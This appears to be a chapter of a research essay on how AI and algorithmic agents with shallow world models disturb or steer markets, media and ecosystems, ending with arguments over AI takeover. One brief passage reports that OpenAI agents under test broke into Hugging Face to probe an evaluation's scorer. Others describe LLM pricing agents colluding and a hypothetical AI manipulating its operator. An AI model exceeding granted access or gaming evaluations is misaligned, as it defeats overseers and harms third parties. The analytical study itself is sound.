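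The smallpox teams could learn by trial and error for much the same reasons as the students with the wheel. Each outbreak was a separate attempt, the teams could tell within weeks from new cases whether containment had worked, and a failure in one district did not ruin the work in another. But trial and error also requires results that people can trust. The cod managers could adjust their quota every year, but they were adjusting it to a misleading number. This is a more serious problem than the delays in the beer game, because waiting longer would not have improved the measurements.

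People also need some knowledge to judge whether a trial is safe. A female cane toad can lay thousands of eggs at a time, so once the hundred toads released in a few Queensland cane fields were breeding, scientists could no longer control the size of the experiment, however small it may have looked at first.

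## Algorithms at work in markets and media

Programs now trade shares, set prices and select what billions of people see online, mostly without an explicit model of the economy or society they affect. People gave them money, data and audiences, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the programs themselves. On 6 May 2010 a program in an American futures market relied on a misleading measurement, and share prices crashed within minutes. The measurement was misleading in much the same way as the catches per boat that the cod managers trusted, which stayed high while the fish disappeared.

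### The crash of 6 May 2010

Share prices were already falling that day, partly because of bad news from Greece. At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These are futures that follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and selling them protected the firm against a further fall in the shares it owned. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

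*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff at the two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, reconstructs what followed. High-frequency traders, firms that use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They avoid holding large positions, so they soon began selling, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Volume rose sharply although few people wanted to keep the contracts, and the higher volume made the program sell faster.

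A simple example shows the positive feedback in the 9% rule. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands m times within the minute. The program's sales in the next minute are then

0.09 × (10,000 + m × this minute's sales)

Sales settle at about 990 contracts a minute if m = 1, about 1,640 if m = 5 and 9,000 if m = 10. Above m ≈ 11, they grow without limit. A seller who watched the price would have slowed down. One lesson in the regulators' report, reprinted in the blog post *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), is that heavy trading is not a reliable sign that a market can absorb large orders.

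Share indices that had already lost over 4% since the previous day fell another 5 to 6% in minutes. At 2:45 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, after which the futures began to recover. Some individual shares kept falling, and a few sold for a cent before the exchanges cancelled those trades. Like the program doing the selling, the safeguard worked without a detailed model of the market. It reacted when orders were about to push the price too far, regardless of who was selling or why.

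Several people disputed the program's role. According to *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), the market-data company Nanex put much of the blame on delays in the system that distributes share prices. Nanex also found that the program had waited for buyers to come to it and made most of its sales after the market had reached its lowest point. The regulators' own figures are consistent with that timing, since the program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45. In the 13 minutes to 2:45, investors selling for longer-term reasons sold more than 80,000 contracts in total, so the program accounted for less than half of that selling.

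In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to that practice. But Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, examined every order in the futures market on the day of the crash and thought it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused it. They found the data consistent with the regulators' explanation.

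The program probably triggered the crash, but the reactions of other programs made it as large as it was. *Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (2017) cites an estimate that, at the peak, 95% of trading was a response to other trading. *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021) describes simulations in which either a smaller sell order or fewer high-frequency traders greatly reduced the fall. The firm got the protection it wanted but did not intend the crash.

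### Programs that learn to keep prices high

The firm's program followed a fixed rule. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) studied whether programs that learn their own rules would compete or keep prices high as a cartel does. The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of model-free learning.

In their main simulation, two firms sell similar products. In each period, each firm's program picks one of 15 prices, which range from slightly below the competitive level to slightly above what a monopolist would charge. The program remembers only the two prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. For every price in every situation, it stores a number, Q, which estimates the total profit from choosing that price, with later profits counting for less. The resulting table has 3,375 numbers,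 most of them wrong at first.

After each period, the program corrects the one number it has just tested:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the new situation)

Here α is the learning rate, which is 0.15 in the main experiment, and δ = 0.95 is the weight on the future. Suppose the old Q is 6, the profit is 0.32 and the best Q in the new situation is 6.4. The new Q is 0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × (0.32 + 0.95 × 6.4) = 6.06. The price did slightly better than expected, so the program becomes slightly more likely to choose it again in that situation. The program picks prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the one with the highest Q.

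The programs had no information about demand and no instructions to cooperate, and they could not communicate. Yet in nearly all runs they settled on prices above the competitive level. Depending on the settings, they gained 70 to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. The average in the main experiment was 85%, which made profits about 44% higher than under competition.

To find out what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. Suppose both programs are charging 1.78, when the competitive price is about 1.47, and one drops to 1.58. By the study's demand equation, its profit rises by about 10% for that period. In the next period both programs charge about 1.55, and each earns about 21% less than before the cut. Prices then climb back, usually within five to seven periods. Over the whole episode, the program that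 cut its price loses 3 to 4% of its discounted profit.

The pair regulates prices, since it returns to high ones after a shock, although neither program chose the level in advance. The high prices also don't seem to be a mistake. When Calvano and colleagues removed the programs' memory, so that neither could punish the other, prices stayed close to the competitive level. Programs with memory still gained 64% of the possible extra profit with three firms and 56% with four.

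The table of Q values is a very shallow model, and much of it applies only to a particular rival. When Calvano and colleagues paired each trained program with a new partner, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

### From simulation to petrol stations

The programs learned slowly, taking an average of 850,000 periods to settle at typical settings, or eight years if a period lasted five minutes. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel object in *Artificial Collusion* that Q-learning reaches such prices only on timescales irrelevant to a firm. They add that the competitors must all use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same time, even though the first alternative pricing rule outperforms it. In their view, firms would need an explicit cartel agreement to arrange this.

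Calvano and colleagues had already acknowledged that learning is slow, but argued that profits begin to rise long before it is complete and that a firm could first train its program in a simulated market. The rematched pairs suggest that such training would help, but that the program would have to relearn most of the coordination with the real competitor. Someone would also have to know enough to write a realistic simulator, as with the neural network that learned to manage simulated fisheries.

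The best field evidence comes from Germany, where every petrol station has had to report its price changes to the authorities in real time since 2013. These prices are public, so competitors' software can read them. Pricing software advertised as using AI became widely available to stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices.

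Assad and colleagues had no list of the stations that used the software, so they looked for sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to oil prices and local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures shifted within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, mostly from the summer of 2017.

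Adopters might have raised their margins anyway, for example because they had better managers, so Assad and colleagues used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether any one station would. A brand's headquarters can subsidise new technology, but the manager at one station probably doesn't influence that decision. In a shorter article with the same title, Clark and Ershov (2023) report that adoption raised margins by about 15%. Margins rose little or not at all at stations with no local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if all of them adopted the software, and did not rise if only some did.

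Better demand prediction alone cannot easily explain this pattern, because stations without competitors would have gained from it too. Assad and colleagues also found that stations in fully automated markets became quicker to match a rival's price cut, but no quicker to match an increase. In a 2021 version of the study, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted the software, as one would expect if the programs had to learn. But even a station that changed its price every ten minutes would make only about 53,000 changes in a year, far fewer than the 850,000 periods in the simulation. If the programs learned to avoid competition, they either learned much faster than simple Q-learning does or learned in some other way.

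The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The 2021 version used three measures of behaviour instead of four, counted about 30% of stations as adopters and reported an average rise in margins of 9%. Nobody outside the industry knows which programs the stations ran, or whether neighbouring stations bought the same one. A shared supplier could coordinate prices much more easily than two independent programs that had to learn by trial and error. The evidence that automated pricing raised margins in some local markets is fairly strong, but it doesn't show how the programs did it.

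### Language models as sellers

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can start setting prices without a long period of trial and error. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put them in charge of competing firms and found that they quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small, seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions made a substantial difference. The high prices were partly due to a concern in the models' reasoning about starting a price war. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that this worries regulators because earlier programs looked less practical, since they needed long training and rivals could exploit them.

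These experiments mostly used identical sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers, using the openly available model DeepSeek-R1. They told some sellers to care about long-term profits and others to care only about the present. Each seller saw its own price, sales and profit, but not the demand equation.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
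|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| One patient model and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Differences between the sellers usually, but not always, weakened the effect. A larger model paired with a smaller one kept prices 21% above the competitive level, with the smaller one following the larger one's lead.

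*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market where all customers buy from the cheapest seller, which makes high prices especially hard to sustain. Models that chose a price every period and saw all past prices, including their rival's, could keep prices high. Other models saw only a summary of past results and set a range of prices, with probabilities, for the next 25 periods. When two of these models competed, their prices moved towards the competitive level. The results therefore depended on how the models received information and gave their answers, as well as on the models themselves.

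Bichler and colleagues also imitated the second kind of seller with a simple search procedure that used no language model. It kept most of its previous pricing plan, gave more weight to prices that had recently been profitable and tried only a few higher ones. This was enough to explain how the language models competed with each other and profited by undercutting slower programs. A seller can therefore do well in this setting without the extensive knowledge of markets that a language model may have gained from textbooks in its training data. Pricing experiments cannot show how deep the internal models of AI systems are.

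All of this evidence comes from simulated markets. Keppo and colleagues mention two real deployments: a small shop where Anthropic's model Claude could set prices, and Delta Airlines' use of generative AI for some domestic fares. They consider such deployments too recent to have produced public data on a useful scale.

### What a ranked feed does to its readers

The program that ranks posts on a social network can affect hundreds of millions of people at once. It typically predicts how likely a user is to react to each post, converts those predictions into a score, and puts the highest-scoring posts first. Suppose a like is worth 1 point and a reply 10. A holiday photo with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. An insult aimed at a politician, with chances of 4% and 2%, scores 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24, so it appears higher. The program's predictions may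 be very accurate, since it learns from billions of past reactions, but the score doesn't account for how the post will affect the user's opinions or an election.

Many people suspected that such programs were polarising voters. In 2023, researchers working with Meta published large experiments run on Facebook and Instagram. One of these, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023), covered more than 20,000 consenting users on each platform for three months around the 2020 US election. Some users saw posts in chronological order instead of the usual ranking. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not change measurably.

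*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan et al., 2023) describes an experiment with 23,377 people that tested a different change. The researchers reduced the content that users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. This had no measurable effect on any of the eight attitudes chosen in advance, including dislike of the other party.

The results are good evidence that changing one person's feed for three months has little effect on that person's politics, but weaker evidence that the ranking does no harm. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced the spread of unreliable news. The comparison group therefore saw the normal ranking for only part of the experiment.

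Newer experiments on X, formerly Twitter, found larger effects. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2025), 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds during the 2024 presidential campaign, so the researchers did not need the company's cooperation. The extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy, and moved them up or down. After ten days, this had shifted people's feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers had chosen the direction of the change beforehand, so they had steered those feelings, if only slightly. They could do this without knowing how a society becomes polarised, as long as they knew which kind of post mattered.

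Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, may explain part of the difference from the Meta results. In 2023 they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became somewhat more conservative on several issues, such as the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts and seeing their posts after switching to the chronological feed.

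The Meta experiment tested only what happens when the ranking is switched off. If the ranking's effects persist after that, as they did on X, the experiment could have found nothing even though the ranking had earlier changed people's views. As with Schindler's lakes, removing something need not undo the effect of adding it. But X and Facebook differ in their users, content and ranking, so the results from X do not show that Facebook's ranking had such an effect. On X, neither switching the ranking on nor switching it off measurably changed how much people disliked the other party.

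### Separating a program from its reach

An experiment that randomly assigns users to different feeds measures the effect of the ranking rule well, because the groups otherwise use the same platform. For the same reason, it can't measure the effect of the platform's reach. A chronological feed on Facebook reaches as many people as a ranked one, and users who switch to it still read posts by people trying to do well in the ranking. If the ranking has made politicians and newspapers more aggressive, both groups see the result, so the comparison doesn't measure it.

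An algorithm that reaches many people can also have a large total effect when its effect on each person is tiny. Suppose a ranking rule changed the vote of one person in 500. Among 150 million voters, it would change 300,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. On a website with 1,000 readers, the same rule would change about two. In an experiment with 10,000 people in each group, it would change about 20 votes, and chance alone commonly produces differences several times as large.

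In small markets, petrol stations' margins rose only if every station adopted a pricing program. The effect therefore doesn't grow in proportion to the number of programs in use, and no fixed share of it can be attributed to any one program. The programs also had the state's live list of every competitor's prices, and nobody has observed the same programs in the same markets without that list.

According to the regulators' report, the investment firm involved in the 2010 crash had carried out another very large sale of E-mini contracts within the previous year. For that earlier sale, it used a mixture of human traders and programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took over five hours, and no crash followed. The firm had the same access to the market on both occasions, so its choice of program probably mattered, although traders were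 also much more nervous on 6 May, the day of the crash.

Deployed systems are also a biased sample, like the species that became famous invaders. Thousands of trading programs run every day without causing a crash, and companies rarely publish the details of their software. Still, the cases show that a program with a very shallow model can have large effects once people have connected it to a market or an audience. Most are weak evidence on whether a program could obtain such access by itself, because a firm or platform had granted it from the start. In July 2026, however, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained access that nobody there had granted them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

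## How deep the models inside AI systems go

Anyone can read the 3,375 numbers in a Q-learning pricing program and see how shallow its model is. A large neural network consists of millions or billions of unlabelled numbers, so researchers must infer what it has learned. They change its task and see where it fails, or they search its internal activity for traces of the world it deals with. The proof that general agents contain world models left this question open, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that researchers still disagree about whether language models have world models.

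### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots, to give directions in Manhattan. Each training example named a start and a destination and then listed the turns between them, such as north, north-east, east. The networks never saw a map. One learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, and another from 91 million random walks through the same 4,580 intersections.

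The shortest-route network found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places. The researchers then forced detours by sometimes replacing the direction a network chose with a random legal one. The table shows how many of the resulting routes were valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Shortest-route network | Random-walk network |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
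| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a forced detour at each turn, about 32% of routes that long would include at least one, and 31% of the routes failed. A single detour therefore seems to have been enough to make a route fail in most cases.

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the networks' directions were consistent. Two routes that reach the same corner and have the same destination should allow the same continuations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortest-route network scored 0.10 on this test and the random-walk network 0.50. The researchers then drew the street map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk network's routes, which included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting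 map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that occasional errors on an otherwise accurate map did not fully explain the network's mistakes.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the same random-walk network and found a good map after all. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the network's internal activity when the taxi was there, with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited that activity to represent a different intersection, the network usually chose a move that suited the new one. The network also tracked the direction of the destination. When they removed this signal, its moves stayed legal but it rarely reached distant places.

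The network's mistakes came from losing track of the taxi's location. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, so signals for the wrong intersections can override a weak signal for the right one. This happened mostly when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and had at least 20 to go. Such situations made up 0.1% of the network's training but 5.4% of the test that produced the strange map. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the network's success rate with detours rose from 63% to 72%.

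In the shortest-route network, however, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections with the same accuracy, although this network also represented where its destination lay. With that and an incomplete map, it gave almost perfect directions as long as nobody forced it off its route.

### Kepler or Newton

Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that applies far beyond planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the law behind them. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions left less than 0.01% of the variation in planets' positions unexplained.

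They then trained it a little further to output the force of gravity on each planet, and gave it the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system. A network that already relied on Newton's law should have needed few examples, but its forces were poor. In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, the researchers searched for the formula that best summarised the forces it predicted. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples, including

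F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which ignores both the distance and the second mass. A comparison model that received the masses, relative positions and velocities directly recovered Newton's law every time. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformer behaved as if it had a collection of rules of thumb, each for a particular task.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the data was encoded. The earlier study had sorted each coordinate into 7,000 bins, which the network at first treated as unrelated symbols, so it never learned precisely which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary numerical coordinates and added noise during training so that the network learned to cope with its own small errors.

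What the network then learned depended on how many past positions it was given. With 100, its activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well, and with only the last two, the reverse was true. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they give the planet's location and how fast it is moving. But the network that fitted ellipses made better long forecasts, because it was less sensitive to noise.

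The ellipse forecasts better, but it is the shallower model because it stays accurate under fewer changes. If the sun suddenly lost half its mass, Newton's law implies that a planet on a circular orbit would escape, while an ellipse fitted to the planet's past positions would still predict its return. Liu and colleagues speculate that networks that compute forces would work better in unfamiliar situations. They trained their own network with a sun of constant mass, so it might also have failed this test.

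### Othello boards and Sokoban plans

Other researchers have found detailed internal models in networks that nobody designed to have them. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million random games of Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs by surrounding them in a line. The network received only lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. The move it rated most likely to come next was illegal only 0.01% of the time. It could not have done this by memorising games, because a network trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves did almost as well on the full range of games.

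Li and colleagues then trained a second, much smaller network to read the board from the first one's internal activity. It got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% when it read an untrained network. To test whether the first network used this information, they altered its activity so that one disc appeared to have changed colour, and compared its predicted moves with those that would be legal on the altered board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) describes a simpler edit, which adds a single vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty".

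Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, requires foresight, because a box pushed into a corner may be stuck for good. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned the game purely from reward over 250 million moves. For each square of the board, they could read from the agent's internal activity whether it would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Together these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The agent extended the routes from both ends, and sometimes dropped one that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made it wait five steps before moving, its plans improved.

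Bush and colleagues also changed the agent's plans by editing its network. In 200 puzzles built for the test, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one, and it normally took the short one. After an edit to the network's last layer, it took the long route 99% of the time, compared with 28% after a random edit of similar size. In puzzles where a box had a short and a long route, the box took the long one 81% of the time after the edit and 4% after a random one. This is strong evidence that "model-free" training can produce an agent that looks ahead. Bush and colleagues leave open whether agents of other kinds would learn to plan in other environments.

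A network can contain a detailed model and still not rely on it in a new task. Vafa and colleagues tested this with Othello in the 2025 study. They assigned each board position a 0 or a 1 at random, trained a transformer on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same answer for different games that led to the same board. A transformer that had learned to play legally scored 0.70 out of 1, no better than an untrained one. When they trained another type of network to reproduce the whole board, its boards often had some discs wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the true board, which was all its original task required.

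The training data also matter. In the 2024 study, a network trained on championship Othello games failed as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves, while one trained on random games played almost perfectly. The taxi networks differed in the same way. Expert games and shortest routes cover only a small part of what is possible, so a network trained on them gets little practice at recovering from a bad position.

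### Language models and digital environments

Large language models are harder to test in this way, because nobody can write down the whole world that their training text describes. Vafa and colleagues instead used a small puzzle about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 always solved it when the clues were complete. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and it scored 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. GPT-4 is now old, so this is poor evidence about current models.

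Some developers now train language models explicitly to predict their surroundings. The Qwen team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes models trained on more than ten million records of agents using command lines, websites, phones and other software. The models predict how the software will respond to an action, such as the error message from a program that runs out of memory. The team reports that agents did better on seven benchmarks if they had this training first. These results are the developer's own and concern software, which an agent can usually restart after a mistake.

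### Running a vending machine

Knowing how each part of a system responds isn't enough to manage it for months. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, published a simulation called Vending-Bench in February 2025 to measure this. A language model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine, paying a fee of $2 a day. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email and sets prices, while demand varies with price, season and weather.

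The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one human who tried. Its worst run ended at $476, slightly less than it started with. Every model had runs that went badly wrong, often over something simple. Some lost track of orders or acted as if goods had arrived before they had, and seldom recovered. In one run the model treated the daily fee as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. The breakdowns didn't coincide with the models' memory filling up, so a lack of space doesn't explain them.

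The mistakes about deliveries resemble those in the beer game, where players lost track of beer they had already ordered. In both cases the agent knew most of what it needed to know but was wrong about the system's current state, much like the taxi that lost its place on a good map.

Vending-Bench 2, a harder version released in November 2025, lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000. Models had become much better at staying solvent, but Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make around $63,000.

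### Sharing a lake

In GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, five copies of a language model fish in the same lake, which starts with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents decide how much to catch and can then discuss it. The remaining fish double each month, up to a limit of 100 tons. The lake collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left.

The margin for error is small. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100, so the fishing can continue indefinitely. If each takes 11, the stock at the start of each month falls from 100 tons to 90, then 70, then 30, and the agents empty the lake in the fourth month.

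Most of the models Piatti and colleagues tested destroyed the fishery, and even the best kept it going for the full year in fewer than 54% of runs. The researchers attributed most failures to the models' inability to work out how their actions would affect the group in the long term. The models did considerably better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everybody fished as they did, which supplied the one piece of causal structure that mattered. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the survival rates are out of date. The two communities on the phosphorus lake show that a group can fail even if every member understands the system perfectly.

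### When conditions change

An agent with a shallow model may do very well until something takes it outside the conditions it learned from. This matters more for steering a system than for disturbing it, because steering requires the agent to keep choosing correctly until it reaches its target. If it has a 90% chance of handling each unfamiliar situation and meets ten of them, it has only about a 35% chance of handling them all. But it can disturb the system with one large effect in any direction, just as a lost taxi driver can still cause an accident.

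A large intervention can also create the unfamiliar conditions. Beckmann and colleagues found that single forced turns disrupted the random-walk network no more than turns the network generated. Problems arose when repeated detours took the taxi into situations that were very rare in training. Similarly, an agent that pushes an ecosystem or an economy hard moves the system away from the states the agent learned from, which makes the agent's model less reliable for steering.

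Wider experience helps, as the random-walk network's results with detours show. But that network, like the one that managed fisheries, learned in simulation, where it could do no real harm. Language models can also learn from their training text, which, as Zhu points out, contains extensive descriptions of actions and their consequences. A model can learn from Schindler's papers what phosphorus does to a lake without fertilising one. For conditions that nobody has yet produced, though, it has to rely on causal knowledge that still holds in them, or on careful trials.

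## Whether the reasoning carries over to advanced AI

An AI that tried to take over a society would create many conditions that nobody has seen before. Some writers conclude that it would fail, however intelligent it was. Their reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can model a complex system, such as a society, in depth.
2. An agent can master the world only with a deep model of it.
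3. So no AI will master the world.

The second premise is false if mastering a system includes merely disturbing it, since moa hunters and refrigerator owners caused enormous changes with shallow models. The premise is more plausible if mastery means steering or regulating the system, although the smallpox campaign achieved its chosen outcome worldwide using a few facts about one virus. Sceptics have defended the premises in different ways.

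### The claim that mathematics excludes general intelligence

The most sweeping defence comes from Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that nobody will ever build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that is at least as intelligent as people or copes about as well with the world they live in. Their argument runs as follows:

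- The only way to build an AGI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
- An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves.
- The brain is a complex system, and nobody can build such a model of a complex system.

They add that an AI could start runaway growth in machine intelligence only if it persuaded people to help it, and that this persuasion would itself require an AGI. They mostly use "impossible" to mean mathematically impossible, like a general procedure for deciding whether any given computer program will ever stop. They think even a machine with the general intelligence of a crow is impossible in this sense.

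As Landgrebe and Smith define them, complex systems change their own parts and boundaries, depend on context and use a supply of energy that keeps them from settling into equilibrium. A statistical model of such a system learns from samples of past behaviour, which become unrepresentative as the system changes. The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the core argument and also applies it to large language models.

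Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith have shown only that nobody can model complex systems with the mathematics now available. The proof that no general procedure can tell whether any given program will stop assumes that such a procedure exists and derives a contradiction, but Landgrebe and Smith derive none from the assumption that somebody has modelled a brain. To rule out that future mathematics could model complex systems, they cite the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport points out that physicists before Newton could have been just as pessimistic.

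He also doubts that an AGI needs an accurate model. A self-driving car can be safer than a human driver without being perfectly safe. Every model leaves things out, and an agent that tried to take everything into account would be too overwhelmed to act. Landgrebe and Smith have answered that they never demanded perfection. They think nobody can model such systems exactly enough to be useful, even when the system is a parrot in a situation it has never met. That claim is much stronger, and it is hard to reconcile with weather forecasts that are useful for more than a week.

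Another reviewer applied the argument to people, who also lack accurate models of storms and stock markets. Either people don't cope with these systems, or coping doesn't require accurate models and a machine might also manage with rough ones. Landgrebe and Smith replied that they had not argued from coping, and that the human mind is not a computer, so what is enough for a person may not be enough for a machine. The reviewer also noted that a model can produce realistic hurricanes even if it can't predict where a particular one will make landfall. Similarly, a machine could be as intelligent as a person without predicting what any actual person will do.

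The weakest step is probably the first one, that engineers must model intelligence before they can build it. The Sokoban agent's designers trained it on reward alone, and it learned to look ahead without being given a theory of planning. Breeders similarly produced fast horses without knowing any genetics. The agent shows that a machine can acquire an ability that its makers never modelled, but Sokoban is a very small world, so the result doesn't establish that anyone can build an AGI this way.

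Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, accepts the argument against AGI but rejects the conclusion that machines will never rule the world. His concern is that people who rely on machines lose their own skills and stop noticing danger; he does not predict a robot government. In 1995, a cruise ship sailing from Bermuda to Boston ended up on a sandbar after the antenna of its satellite navigation system came out of position. The ship had drifted off course for about thirty hours without the crew noticing, and the officer on duty did not report that he had failed to see an important buoy. If whole societies came to depend on machines in this way, the result could be large-scale disturbance that no machine had chosen and that required no general intelligence.

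### Plans that avoid chaos

Heninger and Johnson defend a narrower claim, that chaos limits some abilities however intelligent the agent is. They consider a superintelligence that has unlimited memory and computing power but must obey the laws of physics. It could not do much better than people at a task they already do almost perfectly, or at one that nobody can do well. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page from the same investigation, illustrates this with games. Most people can force a draw at tic-tac-toe, and nobody can predict a pinball's path for more than a few bounces. In chess, by contrast, human play could be improved on a lot, and machines have played better than people since 1997.

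These ceilings rule out plots that require an AI to predict every link in a chain of events when some of the links are chaotic. AI Impacts describes an AI, confined to a computer, that says something to its operator. The remark slightly changes the operator's tone of voice with the next person they speak to, which starts a chain of events that ends with factories building weapons for the AI.

An agent is much more likely to succeed if it can observe the results of its actions and correct its mistakes. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and each works nine times in ten. If the agent can only start the plan and wait, it succeeds 12% of the time. If it can notice when a step has failed and try that step once more, it succeeds 82% of the time. Feedback produces this improvement even though the agent predicts each step no better than before.

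An agent can also choose steps that are easier to predict. Chaos does not by itself prevent ambitious plans. People reached the Moon by building a rocket whose path they could calculate and correct, and by waiting for acceptable weather. Sometimes an agent can remove the chaos. A double pendulum, two rods joined end to end, is a standard example of chaotic motion, but an engineer can hold one upright by shaking its pivot fast enough.

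Nobody has measured how much predictable structure remains for an advanced AI to find. A defender of the chaos argument could claim that people have already found most of it and that the rest is noise, but this claim has to allow for the continued scientific progress that most people expect and still exclude an AI that goes further. Heninger and Johnson themselves think that a superintelligence might find patterns in chaotic systems that people have missed, and that there is plenty of room above human ability in many other tasks. Chaos therefore counts against long, precise plans that the agent cannot correct, but much less against an agent that acts, observes the results and adjusts.

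### Long-range strategy and Swedish test scores

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022) accept for the sake of argument that somebody builds an AI that can plan years ahead. Its opponents would be people equipped with other AI systems, which do short tasks that people can check, such as writing a program or designing a part. The relevant comparison for them is between a firm run entirely by AI and one with AI engineers and a human chief executive.

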